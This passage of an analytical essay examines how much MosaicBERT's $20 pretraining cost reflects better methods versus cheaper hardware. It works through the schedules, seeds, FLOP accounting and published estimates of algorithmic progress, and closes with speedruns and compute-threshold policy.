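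The method is weak at short training times. The learning rate in these runs falls gradually to almost nothing, and models usually improve as it falls, but a checkpoint from early in a long run comes before most of that improvement. At 1.1 million tokens per second, MosaicBERT had completed about 8,500 steps after 1.13 hours, when the learning rate in a 70,000-step run was still at 93% of its peak. Nadeem and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 3,500 steps, so the 1.13 hours is probably an interpolation between steps 7,000 and 10,500.

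The MosaicBERT paper acknowledges that for image classifiers, the most accurate method is a separate run for every point on the curve, each with its own learning-rate schedule, but it rejects this as too expensive. As evidence that the schedule matters little for BERT, it compares runs of 70,000 and 178,000 steps, which have different schedules, and finds that the two curves mostly coincide. This comparison is informative near step 70,000, where the shorter run had finished its learning-rate decay and the longer one was still at about 65% of its peak rate. It is much less informative at step 8,500, where the shorter run had barely begun to decay and the longer one was still warming up, so neither resembles a run designed to end after an hour.

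Izsak and colleagues found that in 24-hour runs, schedules that ended after one day gave a lower loss than schedules meant for three or nine days. They measured loss on unseen text rather than GLUE scores, and fine-tuning may make up some of the difference. Still, a MosaicBERT run planned for one hour might well pass 79.6 sooner than on the published curve, which would make the true cost lower than $22.60. By MosaicML's figures, testing this would have cost about $23 plus fine-tuning.

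### Seeds, error bars and discarded runs

The main comparison between MosaicBERT-Base and the baseline is fairly solid, because each model was trained five times from different random seeds. The longer runs of 178,000 steps have only two or three seeds. The error bars are labeled 95% confidence intervals in the paper's captions but standard deviations in the blog post. The difference hardly matters with five runs, because the two are about the same size.

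Small errors in the GLUE score affect the cost estimate. An extra half point takes about 19% more training time between scores of 79.6 and 82.2, and about 30% more between 82.2 and 83.4, where the curve is flatter. A single run will probably score somewhat above or below the published average.

MosaicML searched for good fine-tuning settings using the baseline BERT-Base and applied them unchanged to MosaicBERT, which if anything favours the baseline.

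The results for BERT-Large are less reliable. Its fine-tuning was unstable, and the MosaicBERT team dropped runs that failed to converge or produced outliers, so some checkpoints are missing from its curve. The team also halved its learning rate on QQP but did not search carefully for better settings. Dropping those runs makes BERT-Large look better, while poor settings make it look worse, so it is hard to say which way the reported speedup of 1.47 times for MosaicBERT-Large is biased. The $20 figure is unaffected because it concerns only the base model.

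### One run and a whole project

The $20 pays for one successful run by someone who already has the training recipe. The MosaicBERT paper does not give the total cost of developing that recipe, but its experiments give a minimum. They include five MosaicBERT-Base runs of about 9 hours each, at least two of 25 hours, at least two MosaicBERT-Large runs of almost 70 hours, and a run on 2,048-token sequences that took over 100 hours. These total more than 330 hours on eight GPUs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is about $6,600, or 330 times the $20 figure. This total excludes the baselines, the ablation experiments and everything that MosaicML tried but did not publish.

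Iandola and colleagues are unusual in estimating both the cost of reproducing their model and the cost of the whole project. The model, SqueezeBERT, is an encoder designed to run quickly on smartphones. They estimate that reproducing it would cost $2,880 if the best fine-tuning settings were already known. This pays for four days of pretraining and up to one day of fine-tuning on a cloud machine with eight V100 GPUs at $24 an hour. They estimate that the whole project, including their initial reproduction of BERT-Base and their experiments with different designs, would cost about $100,000, based on using two such machines half the time for six months. The team used its own GPUs, so both figures estimate what the same computing would cost in the cloud.

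For chemists who train encoders on molecules, a project also takes much more than a single run. Mostafanejad and colleagues pretrained 160 BERT models on written descriptions of molecules to find out how data and model size affect the results. Pretraining and fine-tuning took about 18 months on a university cluster. They estimate that a single run of their largest model, which has BERT-Base's dimensions, would cost about $10,000 on Amazon's cloud. This is more than MosaicBERT's $20 partly because the run uses more data. Ten passes over 95 million molecules come to 27 times as many sequences as MosaicBERT processed to reach a score of 79.6. They also had to discard a run of this model because training broke down, and it broke down again when they repeated the run.

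Training an encoder can also cost less than $20 if the goal is different. Nyalang (2026), in *NE-BERT*, trained a 149-million-parameter encoder for nine languages of northeast India for $7.31. The run took about 17 hours on one A40, a GPU of the A100's generation, which implies a price of $0.43 an hour. Nyalang judged the model by how well it predicted hidden tokens and labelled parts of speech, so its cost can't be compared with the cost of reaching a given GLUE score. The $7.31 covers one run but not the collection of 8.3 million sentences.

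### A checklist for cost claims

Good cost reports let readers redo the calculation. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, do this for a text-generating model with two billion parameters. For each phase of training, they list the tokens, the number of GPUs, the elapsed time and the cost. The total is 22,514 GPU-hours for about $6,900, or $0.31 per GPU-hour, which anyone can replace with a price of their own. For an encoder, a reader should check the following:

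- **Computation:** Find the GPU model and the number of GPU-hours, then apply a current price for that GPU.
- **Scoring:** Make sure that both models' scores come from the same split of the data, with the same measure for each task and the same way of averaging.
- **Fine-tuning:** Look for extra help, such as starting from a model already trained on MNLI, and check that the older model had it too.
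- **Reference model:** Prefer a baseline that the same team retrained over a number copied from an old paper.
- **Schedule:** Find out whether the score comes from a finished run or from a checkpoint partway through a longer one.
- **Reliability:** Count the random seeds and look for discarded runs.
- **Scope:** Check whether the price includes data preparation, fine-tuning, failed runs and the search for good settings.

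## How much of the saving came from better methods

### The comparison on equal hardware

Comparing MosaicBERT with MosaicML's own baseline BERT-Base removes the effects of hardware, prices and data. MosaicBERT reached a GLUE average of 79.6 in 1.13 hours, while the baseline took 1.84 hours. At MosaicML's price, those runs cost about $23 and $37. To reach 83.2, MosaicBERT took 4.6 hours ($92) and the baseline took 11.5 hours ($230). The new design was therefore 1.6 times as fast at the lower score and 2.5 times as fast at the higher one. The MosaicBERT paper gives the second speedup as 2.38, which doesn't match the hours it reports. The speedup was smaller for the large models, at 1.47, with MosaicBERT taking 15.85 hours to reach 83.2 and the baseline taking 23.35.

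MosaicBERT-Base learned faster than the baseline on MNLI, QNLI, QQP and RTE, and about equally fast on the other four tasks. After 178,000 steps, its best scores averaged 85.4 and the baseline's averaged 84.7. RTE accounts for almost nine-tenths of that gap, but its dev set has only 277 examples, so MosaicBERT's 4.8-point lead there amounts to about 13 more correct answers. There is therefore little evidence that the design leads to a higher final score, though it does reach a given score sooner.

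### Fewer operations or faster ones

A training run gets shorter if it needs fewer FLOPs or if the GPUs perform more of them per second. The usual estimate of the FLOPs in a run is

6 × parameters × tokens

because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network computes its predictions and about four more when the program works out the updates. That gives 0.66 billion FLOPs per token for BERT-Base and 0.82 billion for MosaicBERT-Base, which is larger because of its gated units.

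The other quantity needed is throughput, the number of tokens processed per second. The MosaicBERT paper reports 1.1 million for MosaicBERT and 0.4 million for the baseline, but the baseline's throughput was almost certainly closer to 0.9 million. If the baseline's 11.5 hours of training cover the whole 70,000-step run, as they appear to, it processed 36.7 billion tokens at about 0.89 million per second. MosaicML's documentation for an earlier BERT-Base run, also on eight A100s, lists 35.2 billion tokens in 10 hours 38 minutes, or 0.92 million per second. At 0.4 million, the baseline's longer run of 178,000 steps would have taken 65 hours, nearly as long as MosaicBERT-Large's run, but the paper describes it as much shorter.

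The table uses 0.89 million.

| | Baseline BERT-Base | MosaicBERT-Base | Advantage of MosaicBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 0.89 million | 1.1 million | 1.2× |
| FLOPs per second | 585 trillion | 904 trillion | 1.5× |
| Share of peak speed used (MFU) | 23% | 36% | 1.5× |
| ExaFLOP to reach 79.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.05× |
| ExaFLOP to reach 83.2 | 24 | 15 | 1.6× |

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the model's FLOPs per second divided by the GPUs' theoretical peak, which is 312 trillion FLOPs per second for each A100. The MosaicBERT paper lists 39.97% for this run, but its formula gives 36%, although the same formula reproduces the paper's 30.9% for the 40 GB cards.

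MosaicBERT and the baseline needed almost the same number of operations to reach a GLUE score of 79.6, because MosaicBERT learned more from each token but spent more operations on it. Its early lead therefore came from keeping the GPUs busier, which is the purpose of FlashAttention and 16-bit LayerNorm. By 83.2, MosaicBERT also had an advantage in operations, with the baseline needing 1.6 times as many. If the calculation used the paper's figure of 0.4 million tokens per second, the baseline would instead have reached 79.6 with less than half of MosaicBERT's operations.

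These counts are approximate because the formula leaves out the attention scores and treats every position as a real token. MosaicBERT skips padding in its feed-forward layers, so some of its apparent speed gain comes from skipping arithmetic that the formula counts. The effect of padding is probably small at 128 tokens, since the average C4 document is more than three times that long.

### What the baseline had already saved

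By the same formula, Google's 2018 run on about 43 billion tokens took 28 exaFLOP, or 11% of what the hardware could theoretically have done in four days. MosaicML's baseline needed 24 exaFLOP, so it saved little arithmetic. It was cheaper mainly because an A100 offered more speed per dollar and the training software used a larger share of that speed.

The next table breaks down the fall in cost from $1,728 for the 2018 run, at Google's on-demand price, to $92 for MosaicBERT. It assumes that the original BERT-Base would have scored about 83.2 under MosaicML's fine-tuning procedure.

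| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| More peak speed per dollar, 2018 to 2023 | 3.1 |
| Larger share of peak speed used by the baseline | 2.1 |
| Fewer operations needed by the baseline | 1.2 |
| Larger share of peak speed used by MosaicBERT | 1.5 |
| Fewer operations needed by MosaicBERT | 1.6 |
| All together | 19 |

The baseline accounts for a 7.5-fold fall in cost, and MosaicBERT's design for a further 2.5-fold fall. Measured in doublings, about two-thirds of the saving was there before MosaicML changed the network. This split depends on which 2018 price is used. At Google's preemptible rate, the original run cost about $518, and its hardware already cost as little per unit of peak speed as an A100 at $2.50 an hour. The total fall is then much smaller, and MosaicBERT's design accounts for about half of it. The on-demand price is the fairer comparison, because MosaicML's $2.50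 rate was not for machines that the provider could reclaim.

### How this compares with language models generally

Algorithmic efficiency covers only the reduction in operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast it has improved, using published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

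loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic progress in language models" treats a model from a later year as if it had more parameters and more data than it did, by factors that grow exponentially over time. The best-fitting growth rates imply that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of about 2.8 per year.

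At that rate, the operations needed to match BERT-Base would have fallen about 100-fold between October 2018 and March 2023, or 14-fold at the slow end of the interval. The actual fall from Google's run to MosaicBERT was 1.9-fold if the original model's score was 83.2, or threefold if it was only 82.2, as *ELECTRA* reports. That is a fall of between 1.15- and 1.3-fold per year.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such a large gap in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small networks with and without particular innovations to measure how much computation each one saved, and trained networks of different sizes to see whether the savings grew with scale. Most innovations saved the same modest proportion at every size. The large exception was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers.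 That change saved a larger proportion as training budgets grew.

Extrapolated to 13,000 exaFLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the estimated total saving since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 per year. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better division of computation between model size and data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. BERT was already a transformer, so it already had the largest of these savings. MosaicBERT's reduction in operations is about what one would expect from the remaining innovations.

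In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the compute budgets to which their results are applied. The lesson for encoders doesn't depend on that extrapolation, because a BERT-Base run is much closer to the scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested. They also note that FlashAttention reduces training time without changing the number of FLOPs. Studies that measure savings in FLOPs therefore miss all of MosaicBERT's advantage at a GLUE score of 79.6.

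Better data is another possible source of savings, but Ho and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of better algorithms. Patel and Han separated the two in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined seven model recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained networks on the combinations with up to 10 exaFLOP. That limit is between the amounts of compute MosaicBERT used to reach scores of 79.6 and 83.2, although Patel and Han's networks generate text rather than read it in both directions. At the largest amount of compute, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The recipes alone improved by a factor of 1.24 per year, close to the rate for BERT.

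Patel and Han describe the gains from newer recipes and newer text as mostly independent, since adding their effects predicts most of the variation in test scores. But the newest recipe and newest text together reduced computation only about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold predicted by multiplying their separate savings (12.0 × 3.7). Similarly, the innovations Gundlach and colleagues studied saved a factor of 7.9 together, where multiplying the separate savings predicted 21.7. Multiplying published speedups is therefore a poor way to forecast what a combined recipe will achieve.

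Other estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training computation any model has used to reach a given score on a set of benchmarks. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 per year, including training after pretraining.

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
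| BERT-Base to MosaicBERT, 2018–2023 | Operations at equal GLUE score | 1.15–1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Recipes only, up to 10 exaFLOP | 1.24× |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data, up to 10 exaFLOP | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training methods, at typical budgets of notable models | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Methods and data, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Epoch AI | All training, by judgment | 10× (2–50×) |
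| MIRI | Catching up with a benchmark score | 60× |

The estimates vary partly because they answer different questions. The low ones come from small-scale experiments that change one thing at a time, while the high ones come from comparing released models, which differ in many ways at once, including how closely their developers trained them for the benchmarks. The comparisons are also statistically fragile. In an Epoch AI article, Anson Ho reports an objection by the economist Parker Whitfill that the assumptions behind Ho and colleagues' estimate could make it as much as nine times too high. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own earlier work.

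### Whether new encoder designs survive a fair test

Many claimed improvements disappear when someone else tests them. The MosaicBERT paper cites *Cramming* and *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) as reporting many changes to BERT that failed to improve accuracy. MosaicBERT's own speedup was measured against a strong baseline, which already had fast data loading, 16-bit arithmetic and a large batch.

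ModernBERT had no baseline trained on the same data when it appeared, because its training data was not public. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) provides one by comparing a French ModernBERT with CamemBERTaV2, an encoder that uses the older DeBERTaV3 design and was trained on the same text. The older design learned more from the same amount of text and scored higher overall, but ModernBERT trained and ran faster and still improved on BERT and RoBERTa. A DeBERTaV3-based encoder also did better in Znotins's Latvian comparison. Much of the progress in both MosaicBERT and ModernBERT is therefore in speed. Cleaner text made the French models learn faster without raising their final scores much, so it might reduce the training needed to reach a given score even where it does not produce a better encoder.

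The size of the network also affects the cost. In *Training compute-optimal transformer encoder models*, Dervishi, Allauzen and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of encoders to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens. They found that encoders need 10 to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as models that generate text. The resulting models, called OptiBERT, matched or beat ModernBERT on GLUE with far fewer FLOPs.

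A common rule for text-generating models is about 20 tokens per parameter, which would put the best ratio for encoders between 200 and 2,000. MosaicBERT-Base had processed only 33 tokens per parameter when it reached 79.6, and 133 when it reached 83.2, so a smaller network might have reached either score for less money. MosaicML's results also suggest this, since MosaicBERT-Large overtook the base model only when the base model had processed nearly 700 tokens per parameter.

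### Speedruns

Since MosaicBERT, open competitions called speedruns have become a common way to test training improvements. Contributors modify a shared training script and try to reach a fixed score as quickly as possible. The best-known speedrun, started by Keller Jordan, uses a 124-million-parameter text generator based on nanoGPT, a simple reimplementation of GPT-2.

In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026) set up a similar competition for networks that make predictions from tables. Contributors cut the training time on one GPU from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, a factor of 81. The final version needed 22 times fewer training datasets and processed each one 3.7 times faster. Some entries improved only speed, including one that cut the time from 10.10 to 9.26 minutes with the same number of datasets.

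The factor of 81 is far larger than MosaicBERT's 2.5 partly because its starting point was weaker. The original script used 32-bit arithmetic and a low learning rate. A single entry that corrected both and rewrote the attention code cut the time from 54.41 minutes to 10.10. MosaicML's baseline already had 16-bit arithmetic and a tuned recipe, so there was less left to gain.

Progress is slow once many people have worked on the same training script. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, working for two weeks on a version of the nanoGPT competition. Contributors can change the optimizer, the starting values and related settings, but not the network or the data. In May 2026, Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. That 2% reduction took about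 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 hours, roughly 1,500 times the GPU-hours of MosaicBERT's $20 run.

This version of the competition counts steps and ignores time, so a method that makes each step slower can still win. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, but when Prime Intellect required original ideas, none of them beat the baseline. They also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. Removing some components and retuning the rest improved the final result by about 20 steps.

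### Cheaper access and a moving frontier

MosaicBERT made it cheaper to pretrain an encoder to the quality BERT had reached in 2018. It did not set a new high in quality, since RoBERTa-Base had scored higher in 2019. Forecasters who use efficiency gains to predict AI progress need to distinguish reductions in cost from improvements in the best available models.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of training computation, release date and developer on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the highest-scoring models, computation explained 80–90% of performance. It grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But the least computation that any major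 developer used to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

These figures seem to contradict the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. The results probably differ because Mertens and colleagues count every technique, including better data and learning from a larger model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their experiments. Learning from a larger model, called distillation, can save a lot of computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small encoder that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT itself, so the saving depends on someone having already trained the larger model.

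The rate matters for policy because some proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of the rate from 3 to 60 per year, argues that regulators would have to keep lowering these thresholds, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters.

The share of the saving that came from better methods also matters for forecasts of AI systems speeding up AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether this could make progress accelerate without additional hardware. His central estimate of efficiency growth is 2.5 per year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He bases this estimate mainly on the cost of running models, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates has fallen about threefold per year after allowing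 for cheaper hardware. Progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

MosaicBERT is weak evidence for any of these forecasts, because its network is tiny by current standards and its low price reflects several kinds of progress. At equal quality, the number of operations fell by a factor of two or three, so the 86-fold fall in price, from $1,728 to $20, overstates the gain in algorithmic efficiency.
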